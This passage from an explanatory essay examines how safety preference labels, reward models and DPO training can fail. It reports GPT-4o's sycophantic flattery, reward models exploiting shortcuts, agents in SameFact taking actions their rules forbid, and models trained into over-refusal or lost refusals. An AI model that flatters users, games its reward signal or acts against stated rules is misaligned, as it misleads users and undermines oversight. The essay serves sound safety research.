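Chehbouni's auditors were AI researchers, and the WildGuardMix labels came from students. Specialists know more about the subject, but their verdicts can serve as gold labels only if those verdicts are reasonably stable and follow the written policy.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether experts' judgements stay the same over time, though not on safety. Nine experts from natural language processing and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The researchers don't give the number of scores, and these percentages would fit a sample of only eight. A one-point change may also matter little in a preference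 pair if the expert still ranks the two responses in the same order.

A second difficulty is that experts may be unable to write down the standard they apply. In the same study, Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, using either the expert's professional background alone or the background plus the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, and more accurate for only one. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they rationalised their scores afterwards, since they described their criteria only after scoring. Both explanations are plausible, but the small model or the editing technique may have handled longer descriptions badly. No human tried to apply the criteria, which would have been a better test of whether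 they were usable.

For safety, the most discouraging evidence comes from the three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues asked to rate replies to mental health messages. They had spent 90 minutes calibrating their use of the rubric, yet their pooled intraclass correlation was only 0.269. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.525. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, each with reliability $r$, is

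$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

By this formula, a developer would need about nine such psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the threshold that the researchers use for excellent reliability.

Interviews showed why the three experts disagreed. The first looked primarily for anything that could hurt the user and was satisfied if a reply avoided it. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The second would presumably mark down the curt refusal, while the first might accept it. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the system to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

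That demand produced the lowest agreement in the study, on how well replies communicated the system's limits. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that the safety-minded psychiatrist rated 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values that averaging cannot resolve.

They are right about averaging, but a written policy could resolve much of this conflict. If the policy required an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, all three psychiatrists could check for one, including those who considered it unnecessary. The psychiatrists were deciding what the standard should be, whereas an auditor only has to apply an existing one. Developers need both kinds of work, but they should get the experts' views while writing the policy rather than discover them in the audit results.

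The third psychiatrist's scores also need careful interpretation. This person gave the lowest scores for quality and the highest for severity and likelihood of harm, averaging 4.73 and 4.78, which the researchers interpret as a consistent outlook. But in the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, while in the results a higher score means more harm. If the methods section is correct, the psychiatrist who rated quality lowest also rated the replies least harmful. That seems more likely than a near-maximum average for harm.

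Clinicians seem to agree more when the standard is already spelled out as specific behaviours. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians worked from a list of such behaviours and reached an alpha of 0.77, compared with a pooled alpha of 0.147 for the psychiatrists. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the same test, credits narrower questions and a structured flow between them with helping AI graders and human experts reach agreement of at least 0.77.

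In Bentley's study, three clinicians rated each conversation, one of them a psychologist with a doctorate. They split two to one in 113 cases, and the psychologist was the dissenter in only seven of these, although chance would predict about 38. The other raters may have been learning to rate as the psychologists did, because the raters had trained together and received feedback during the study. The result therefore doesn't establish that one senior expert could replace the panel.

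*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) also reports fairly good agreement. Six mental health professionals answered five yes-or-no questions about replies to people in crisis, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.697. They judged whether each reply showed empathy, offered a sound way to manage emotions, explored the person's concerns, checked for risk and referred the person to outside help. The warm reply to the distressed user would get a yes on at least three questions (empathy, checking for risk and referral), while the curt refusal would get none.

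However, none of the five questions is about whether the reply contains dangerous information. A reply that listed the deadliest combination of medicines and added a crisis line would earn a point for the referral and so score higher than the curt refusal. Even if six professionals agreed on that result, it would violate the first clause of the fictional policy. The people who wrote the policy should therefore test the experts' form before an audit begins, using a few pairs whose intended judgement they already know.

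## From the pairs to the model's behaviour

Even if an audit finds that every label matches the written policy, the trained model may still break that policy. The model learns from anything that distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and training also changes the probability of responses that appear in none of the pairs.

### A shortcut that predicts the labels better than safety does

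Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs one response contains an apology and one avoids harm, and that these may or may not be the same response. The apology is in the chosen response in 90% of pairs, and the chosen response is the one that avoids harm in 80%. Suppose also that the two are independent given the label. The pairs then divide as follows:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
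| Apologises and avoids harm | Does neither | 720 |
| Apologises but is harmful | Avoids harm without apologising | 180 |
| Avoids harm without apologising | Apologises but is harmful | 80 |
| Does neither | Apologises and avoids harm | 20 |

The two traits conflict in the 260 pairs of the middle rows, and the chosen response is the apologetic but harmful one in 180 of them. A model fitted to these pairs will therefore assign a probability of 180/260, or about 69%, to the harmful response being chosen. In Bradley-Terry terms, an apology adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ to a response's score and avoiding harm adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The harmful response scores 0.81 higher, which gives the same probability, $\sigma(0.81) \approx 69\%$.

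This can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose annotators always choose the response that avoids harm, but the model in training identifies that response correctly in only 80% of pairs, while it always detects an apology. The model's detection of safety then matches the annotators' choice in 80% of pairs, and the arithmetic is the same.

A reward model that always scores the apologetic response higher predicts 90% of the labels on new pairs from the same source. As with an annotator's supposed rule, only pairs where the apology and the safe content are in different responses can reveal the shortcut. Training on such pairs also helps. If the developer adds 300 pairs in which a safe reply without an apology is preferred to a harmful one with an apology, 380 of the conflicting pairs favour the safe reply and 180 favour the apologetic one. The fitted model then favours the safe reply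 68% of the time.

### How comparing two refusals can teach compliance

DPO has a further problem, because its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. Suppose a model gives the warm reply a probability of 0.40 and the curt refusal 0.20 before training, then 0.10 and 0.01 afterwards. The warm reply was twice as likely as the refusal and is now ten times as likely, so the loss has fallen. But the combined probability of the two responses has dropped from 0.60 to 0.11, so other responses must have gained 0.49.

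*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the probability of chosen responses *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability shifts to responses that are about as good, such as other caring replies. They call it catastrophic if the probability shifts to much worse ones, such as a list of dangerous combinations.

The researchers first produced this effect in a very simple setting. They gave a model a statement, and it output a single token (a word or piece of a word) to indicate whether it agreed. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that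 gained included "No" and "Never". With clearly opposed answers, such as "Yes" over "No", the preferred token also lost probability, but mostly to variants of itself such as "yes".

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its score is the product of that vector with the model's current internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the internal state in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, so the score of every token changes in proportion to

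$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

An invented example with two-number vectors shows what can go wrong. The first number records how negative a word is, and the second how ordinary it is as a short answer. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1). Both words are negative, so the subtraction removes most of the negativity and leaves mainly "ordinary short answer". Moving one unit in this direction raises the score of "No" by 0.8 and that of "Yes" by 1.2, and lowers that of "Never" by 0.24. If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", then after ten units it is at 24% "No" and 76% "Yes". Training has still succeeded by the measure DPO uses, because "Never" has practically disappeared.

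For longer responses, the model's internal states while it processes each response matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{+},\ \sum_k h_k^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^{+} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k^{+}$ and $h_k^{-}$ are the internal states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The score is high when the two responses produce similar states. To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the chosen responses lost. An earlier suggestion, counting how many characters or words differ between the responses, did not predict the loss.

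Their safety experiment is the most relevant to preference pairs. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and had each of two models write two responses to every prompt. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals and non-refusals, and refusals counted as better. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. These models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO:

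| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. No non-refusal had beaten a refusal in any of the pairs. The researchers also got similar results when they broke ties at random, so better judgement about which refusal was preferable would probably not have helped.

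The warm reply and the curt refusal form a pair of this kind. An annotator who correctly chooses the warm reply, because the written policy asks for care, could contribute to a model that lists the medicines. The risk depends on how similarly the model represents the two replies, and a warm reply with a question and a crisis line may differ enough from a one-sentence refusal to avoid it. Nobody can tell whether they do by reading them, so a score computed from the model's internal states is useful.

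Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop in refusals and raised them. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Training on pairs built from SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses, which came from many models, also avoided the problem. The first remedy has a drawback when the pairs contain distinctions the developer cares about, because it tends to discard the comparisons between two refusals that teach a model *how* to refuse.

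Later work confirms the displacement but not always the loss of refusals. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses can both fall when a small model, Pythia-410M, is trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. *Suan* (2026) found that the probability of chosen responses fell markedly in Gemma-2, both with DPO and with a safety-focused variant. Yet across the models in that study, the two methods gave some of the best harmlessness scores and increased over-refusal, so displacement can evidently accompany too many refusals as well as too few. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a loss with an added imitation term largely suppressed the fall, although the study did not test the loss without that term. The first two studies used models that are small or a few years old, so their results can't show how often displacement happens in the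 largest current systems, whose developers may use other training methods.

### When the two responses come from different models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that preference pairs work badly for safety when a stronger model writes the chosen response and the model being trained supplies the rejected one. Developers often build pairs this way, which saves paying annotators and seems to guarantee a clear contrast.

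They started with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and first trained each to imitate good responses from a general and a safety dataset. They then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs. The prompts were always the same ones from PKU-SafeRLHF, but the source of the two responses varied. For the safety test, each model answered 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the share of answers that got a 5. Results for three of the models were:

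| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by humans in the original data, against the model's own response | 64% | 56% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's response, against the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models, picked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |

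On general tests of reasoning and knowledge, the source of the pairs made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues attribute the safety results to shortcuts. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated them from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. A model can fit such data by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about harm. When both responses came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier separated them less well.

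However, they could not find the shortcut. With the human-chosen pairs, the model they used for this had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the responses, 60% when they removed formatting debris, and 53% when they kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. Their explanation remains plausible, because style involves much more than length and formatting, but it is based mainly on how easily the classifier separated the responses.

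The comparison also changes both where the responses come from and how the chosen one is picked. In the GPT-4o condition, nobody checked which response was safer. GPT-4o's was automatically the chosen one, even if the model's own response was a perfectly good refusal. The response that humans chose in the original data might also have been harmful. The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, because a reward model picked the winner both from the pool of 11 and from the model's own responses. Over all six models, using the model's own responses lowered the attack success rate by an average of about 8 percentage points compared with the pool of 11, and about 40 points compared with the GPT-4o pairs. Much of the dramatic result may therefore come from labelling responses by their author instead of by their safety.

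The safety test used 100 prompts, so a rate of 16% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. It also contained only harmful requests, so a model could have scored well by refusing everything.

Later reports also support using a model's own responses, though for different reasons. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two kinds of chosen response for safety pairs, using a small model. Refusals written by people were very improbable under the model, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Training on refusals that the model had written in response to special instructions had neither effect. Unfamiliar chosen responses were therefore associated with too many refusals in this study, but with too much compliance in the earlier one.

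*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also builds pairs from the model's own samples, and skips any prompt that yields no safe sample. This avoids the pairs with two harmful responses that Chehbouni and colleagues often found in Anthropic's data. But the model most needs training on the skipped prompts, so a developer would want to write safe responses to them by hand. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the most useful kind of pair changes as training goes on. In Razin's experiment, the pairs that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct stop refusing came entirely from the model itself. Taking both responses from the same model removes one kind of shortcut, but the responses still have to differ in safety.

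### What reward models prefer

In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models in isolation. They turned existing datasets about safety, morality, ethics and social bias into pairs of responses and checked which response each reward model scored higher. The safety part has 1,183 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt.

The first version of the paper covered five older reward models and two chat models serving as reward models. None chose the safe response in more than 70.5% of the safety pairs, and Beaver, from the Peking University group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, chose it in only 14.2%. A model that couldn't tell safe responses from unsafe ones would score about 50%, so Beaver evidently could tell them apart and preferred the unsafe ones, although the researchers describe its result as a failure to discriminate. A reward model trained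 only on the group's helpfulness labels might well behave like this, because the response that does as the user asks is usually the more helpful one. In that case, the labels were right, but someone used them for the wrong purpose.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez have since retitled the paper *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* and extended it to 27 models, examining five strong ones closely. The results for safety and morality are much better. In 88–95% of short stories, the five give the higher score to the action that follows a social norm, without being given the norm. Models that do well on the original RewardBench also tend to do well on the safety pairs.

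Social bias remains. One of their tests offers two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A model called Skywork-8B favoured the stereotype in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but favoured the opposite in 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion. These preferences nearly cancel, so its overall rate of choosing the stereotype, about 51%, looks neutral. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the reverse. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, likewise found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

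One of the five reward models, InternLM2-7B, seems to have learned a shortcut for avoiding stereotypes. It preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotypical one that fitted the context in 56% of pairs, which resembles a refusal triggered by a sensitive word. However, the figure dropped to about 13% when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, so the result depends heavily on the format of the question. The tests are also all in English, and the researchers did not train any language model with these reward models to see whether the preferences carry over.

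Annotators may not be responsible for these biases. Another of the five models, INF-ORM-70B, was trained on data derived from Skywork's preference data, but the two performed differently in a test that changed only the gendered words in a sentence. Skywork preferred the male version about 73% of the time and INF-ORM about 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Reward models also start out as language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced significant differences in the values of ten leading open reward models to the language models they started from. The preference data may therefore not be at fault when a score is biased, in which case relabelling them may not remove the bias.

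### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The case shows how a model can depart from a written policy while the developer's tests look good. The feedback came from ChatGPT's users, not from annotators applying guidelines, so the case isn't evidence that annotators' labels were faulty.

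According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model began validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions, although OpenAI's public policy, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

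Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

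The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were among the things it measured. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts the same ratings. The testers' impressions did not depend on those ratings, and the testers compared the model with a policy they knew well. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and will add sycophancy to its tests. It has not published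 an experiment that removes the ratings from training but keeps the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

### Testing the policy clause by clause

A developer can look for such gaps by going through the written policy and testing each clause. The method is to identify the fact on which a clause depends, write two prompts that differ only in that fact, and check that the response changes. Other pairs of prompts differ in something the clause ignores, and there the response should stay the same. For the fictional clause about responding to distress, a user asks which medicines in the cabinet are dangerous to combine, and the developer varies the rest:

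| Difference between the two prompts | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The user says everything has fallen apart, or says they are sorting the cabinet to avoid mistakes | Support in the first case, ordinary safety information in the second |
| The sign of distress is in the latest message, or two messages earlier | Support in both |
| The user is 25, or 60 | No change |
| The user begins with "Sorry to bother you", or doesn't | No change |

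For the first row, the developer can calculate

$$\Delta = P(\text{support} \mid \text{distress}) - P(\text{support} \mid \text{no distress})$$

Developers need to know how often a model offers a crisis line in conversations with distress and in those without, as well as the difference, $\Delta$. If the rates are 95% and 90%, the model looks safe on the first rate alone, but $\Delta$ is only 5 points and the model is reacting to the subject of medicines. If the rates are 10% and 5%, $\Delta$ is the same, but the clause has little effect and the model rarely offers the line at all. Developers also need enough prompts to measure $\Delta$ precisely. With 50 matched pairs and rates of 90% and 20%, the margin of error is about ±14 points, and using 200 pairs halves it.

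In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this design to AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The two situations in a pair differ in only one fact, such as whether the applicable rule permits the upload. There are four kinds of fact: whether someone authorised the action, whether a rule allows it, what effect it would have, and whether it stays within the agreed purpose or consent.

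The researchers tested six current open models in three ways. They asked for a verdict on the action, offered a choice between taking it and stopping, and let the model continue freely with whatever action it liked. The figures are the difference, in percentage points, that the safety fact made:

| Model | Verdict | Act or stop | Free choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
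| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM-4.7-Flash called 59.4% of the unsafe actions unsafe and almost none of the safe ones. But when it was free to act, it took the action in 98.3% of the unsafe cases and all of the safe ones. Even where an explicit rule forbade the action, the safety fact shifted its verdicts by 87.2 points and its actions by only 4.4. Asking a model whether an action breaks the policy is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does. In a follow-up experiment, changing only the format, by presenting the decision as a checkpoint, increased the effect of the safety fact in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points.

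*SameFact* is a good model for the first half of a clause-by-clause test. Two annotators independently checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 105 of them on all five criteria, including that only one fact had changed. The criterion that pairs failed most often was whether the "unsafe" version was unsafe, which both annotators accepted for 107 pairs. But the facts don't come from any developer's written policy, and the study looks only at an agent's first action, not at conversations. It also has no pairs that differ in an irrelevant detail, so it tests whether models respond when they should, but not whether they also respond when they shouldn't.

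### Telling a labelling fault from a training fault

A failed clause test shows that something went wrong between the policy and the model, but not where. To find out, the developer can use the same items at every stage. The policy's writers draft responses to the test prompts, pair them, and set the gold labels. Annotators then label the pairs under the original guidelines, the reward model scores them, and the trained model answers the prompts itself.

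| Annotators | Reward model | Trained model | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Guidelines or labelling |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Training of the reward model: a shortcut, too few pairs of this kind, or a bias from pretraining |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Training of the language model: displacement, or another reward signal that outweighs this one |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Labelling, but other data compensated for it |

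Suppose annotators prefer the safe reply without an apology in 95 of 100 test pairs, but the reward model scores it higher in only 30. The developer then needs more training pairs in which the unsafe reply is the one that apologises, not more careful annotators. The test pairs have to be new, because a reward model may have memorised the labels of the pairs it trained on.

With DPO, the developer can compute the implicit scores of the two responses in a pair and compare them with what the model writes. The scores and the model's behaviour can differ completely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, which used pairs the model itself had generated, the implicit scores ranked practically every training pair correctly, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote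 freely. Sixteen is a small sample, but a model that had learned to refuse would be very unlikely to fail on all of them.

Reward models and language models can also learn different things from the same labels. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained both on the same 1,000 pairs of advice to study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the main comparison, none of the language models came close to the reward model. A result at one stage therefore doesn't predict the result at the other, so developers have to test both.

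The effect of preference pairs also depends on the starting model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) to train two versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. Both refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, as one would expect from voters who dislike refusals. The refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version and by 6.8 in the other, which had seen safety material late in pretraining. The votes explain why both versions refused less, and pretraining explains why the drops differed in size.

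The table gives only the most likely fault, because several can occur together. To confirm a diagnosis, the developer can change one stage and train again. If corrected labels repair the behaviour and a control run with the old labels doesn't, the labels caused the fault. A change that doesn't repair the behaviour can also help, by ruling out a cause. Razin's random tie-breaking replaced the reward model's choice between similar responses with a coin toss, and refusals still collapsed, so the fault lay in comparing those responses at all.

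## Written rules and AI graders in place of annotators

If the labels are at fault, a developer can rewrite the guidelines and pay people to label the pairs again. The main alternative is to give written rules to an AI grader and train on its verdicts. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such methods after training on human safety labels had produced models they didn't want. An AI grader isn't affected by boredom, and it works from the same text for every response. But it still interprets that text using whatever ideas of harm it acquired in its own training.

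### Why the laboratories wanted an alternative

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, report that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They say this was ultimately because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, but they also blame their own instructions. They had asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which was often the evasive one. In a footnote, they add the explanation from their previous paper, that asking for the more *harmful* response may have had the same effect.

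For later tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on harmlessness labels then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the model trained only to be helpful. The researchers attribute this to the new instruction, but they had also changed the company that supplied the workers, so the instruction may not explain all of it. Still, if one sentence of guidance can change people's choices that much, better guidelines might have solved a good part of the problem without an AI grader.

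Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI make a similar diagnosis in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They argue that annotators with underspecified instructions may fall back on personal biases, and that the resulting models can be overcautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The warm reply in the fictional example also gives a crisis line number. An annotator with this habit would choose that reply, as the written policy intends, so the habit would go unnoticed until a user abroad received a number they couldn't use.

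### Principles for an AI grader

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. It then criticises and rewrites its answer several times, each time using a written principle, and the researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each prompt, and an AI grader chooses the better one according to a principle picked at random from a list of 16. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers then train a reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

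The grader's probabilities for the two responses serve as the label, so the label can reflect uncertainty. When the researchers had the grader reason step by step first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, while a 99% label corresponds to $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$.

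The trained model was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers preferred it to models trained on human harmlessness labels. But with too much training, it became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, although they judged it informally.

General principles leave the grader a great deal to decide. Mu and colleagues criticise the method for this, noting that "choose the response that is less harmful" doesn't define harm. Given that principle, a grader comparing the warm reply with the curt refusal could choose either, but it would almost certainly choose the warm reply if it drew the principle about a friendly person. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the rewritten answers were.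 The model may have relied mainly on an idea of harm it already had, or the extra principles may have added little because many were very similar.

### Rules broken into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues tried to leave the grader less discretion. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards, works as follows:

1. The developer writes a policy that sorts requests into categories and gives a type of response for each. The model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with care. A request for methods of self-harm belongs in the last group.
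2. Researchers break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or provides some of what the user asked for. Rules state which combinations are ideal and which are unacceptable.
3. A language model acts as the grader. It considers one proposition at a time and answers yes or no, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
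4. Researchers label 518 responses by hand and use them to improve the grader's instructions.
5. A program fits a weight to each proposition, using about 6,700 prompts with four machine-written responses each. The researchers have these responses written to order, for instance one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer, so they know the correct ranking in advance.
6. During training, the weighted sum is added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only from helpfulness labels.

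The total reward is therefore

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The method treats the probability that a response belongs to a whole class, such as "ideal", in the same way. To find the weights, the program minimises $\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$ over pairs of responses. This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

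Suppose there are only two propositions, "acknowledges the user's distress" with a weight of 1.5 and "contains dangerous information" with a weight of −3. With invented scores, three replies to the distressed user come out like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Acknowledges distress | Dangerous information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.29 |
| Curt refusal | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
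| List of combinations | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.70 |

The helpfulness model alone would have ranked the list first. Adding the rules reverses this and also puts the warm reply well above the refusal, without a human comparing the two.

The method depends on an accurate grader. Mu and colleagues found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. But their smallest grader judged the propositions correctly only 43.8% of the time on average, and their largest 93.6%. If classifying a response took five correct answers and mistakes were independent, the largest grader would classify only $0.936^5 \approx 72\%$ of responses correctly. The mistakes also seem to have been biased toward refusal, since models trained with small graders learned mainly to refuse.

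### What the comparison with human labels shows

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. One learned only from helpfulness labels, another also learned from human safety labels, and the third used the rules. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
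|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained on human labels. But the model with no safety training also outscored the one trained on human labels, and it was only 1.3 points behind the rule-trained model, a gap within the margin of error. The first percentage seems to cover all 353 test prompts, of which only 70 called for a refusal. If so, about ten of the rule-trained model's answers were unsafe. If all ten were replies to those 70 prompts, the model failed on about one in seven.

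Another test used 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, rated 98.8% of answers safe for the model trained on human labels, 95.2% for the one trained with rules and 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model. By this measure, the rules made the model safer than helpfulness training alone, but it still gave about four times as many unsafe answers as the model trained on human labels. F1 weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who considers unsafe answers much worse might still choose the human labels.

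The experiment's annotators also followed detailed guidelines, which Röttger would call prescriptive labelling, so the experiment doesn't test rules against untutored intuition. The annotators already knew the policy and had been labelling similar prompts under similar instructions for several months. They rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of a request that called for one earned a 7, a long-winded refusal earned less, and any disallowed content earned a 1.

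The worst problem with the human data was the choice of responses. The first model trained on the data refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers found that only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a refusal marked as bad, because nobody had told annotators how many bad refusals to include. Overall, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The researchers corrected this by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the figures above come from the corrected data. Annotators who followed the guidelines perfectly could have produced the same imbalance. Rule-Based Rewards avoid it because the grader penalises each needless refusal the model produces in training.

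For both methods, members of the research team decided which response each prompt deserved and classified the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. On Coyne's extension account, people who know the policy this well are suitable judges. But the team had also written the propositions and tuned the grader to its own labels, whereas the annotators had to learn the policy from guidelines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some of the policy is lost when it reaches the reward through annotators, but it can't show how much of that loss came from their intuitions.

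### What people still do

*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, gives the rules to the trained model as well. The model learns the text of the policy and reasons about it before answering, so it has to interpret the policy for each request.

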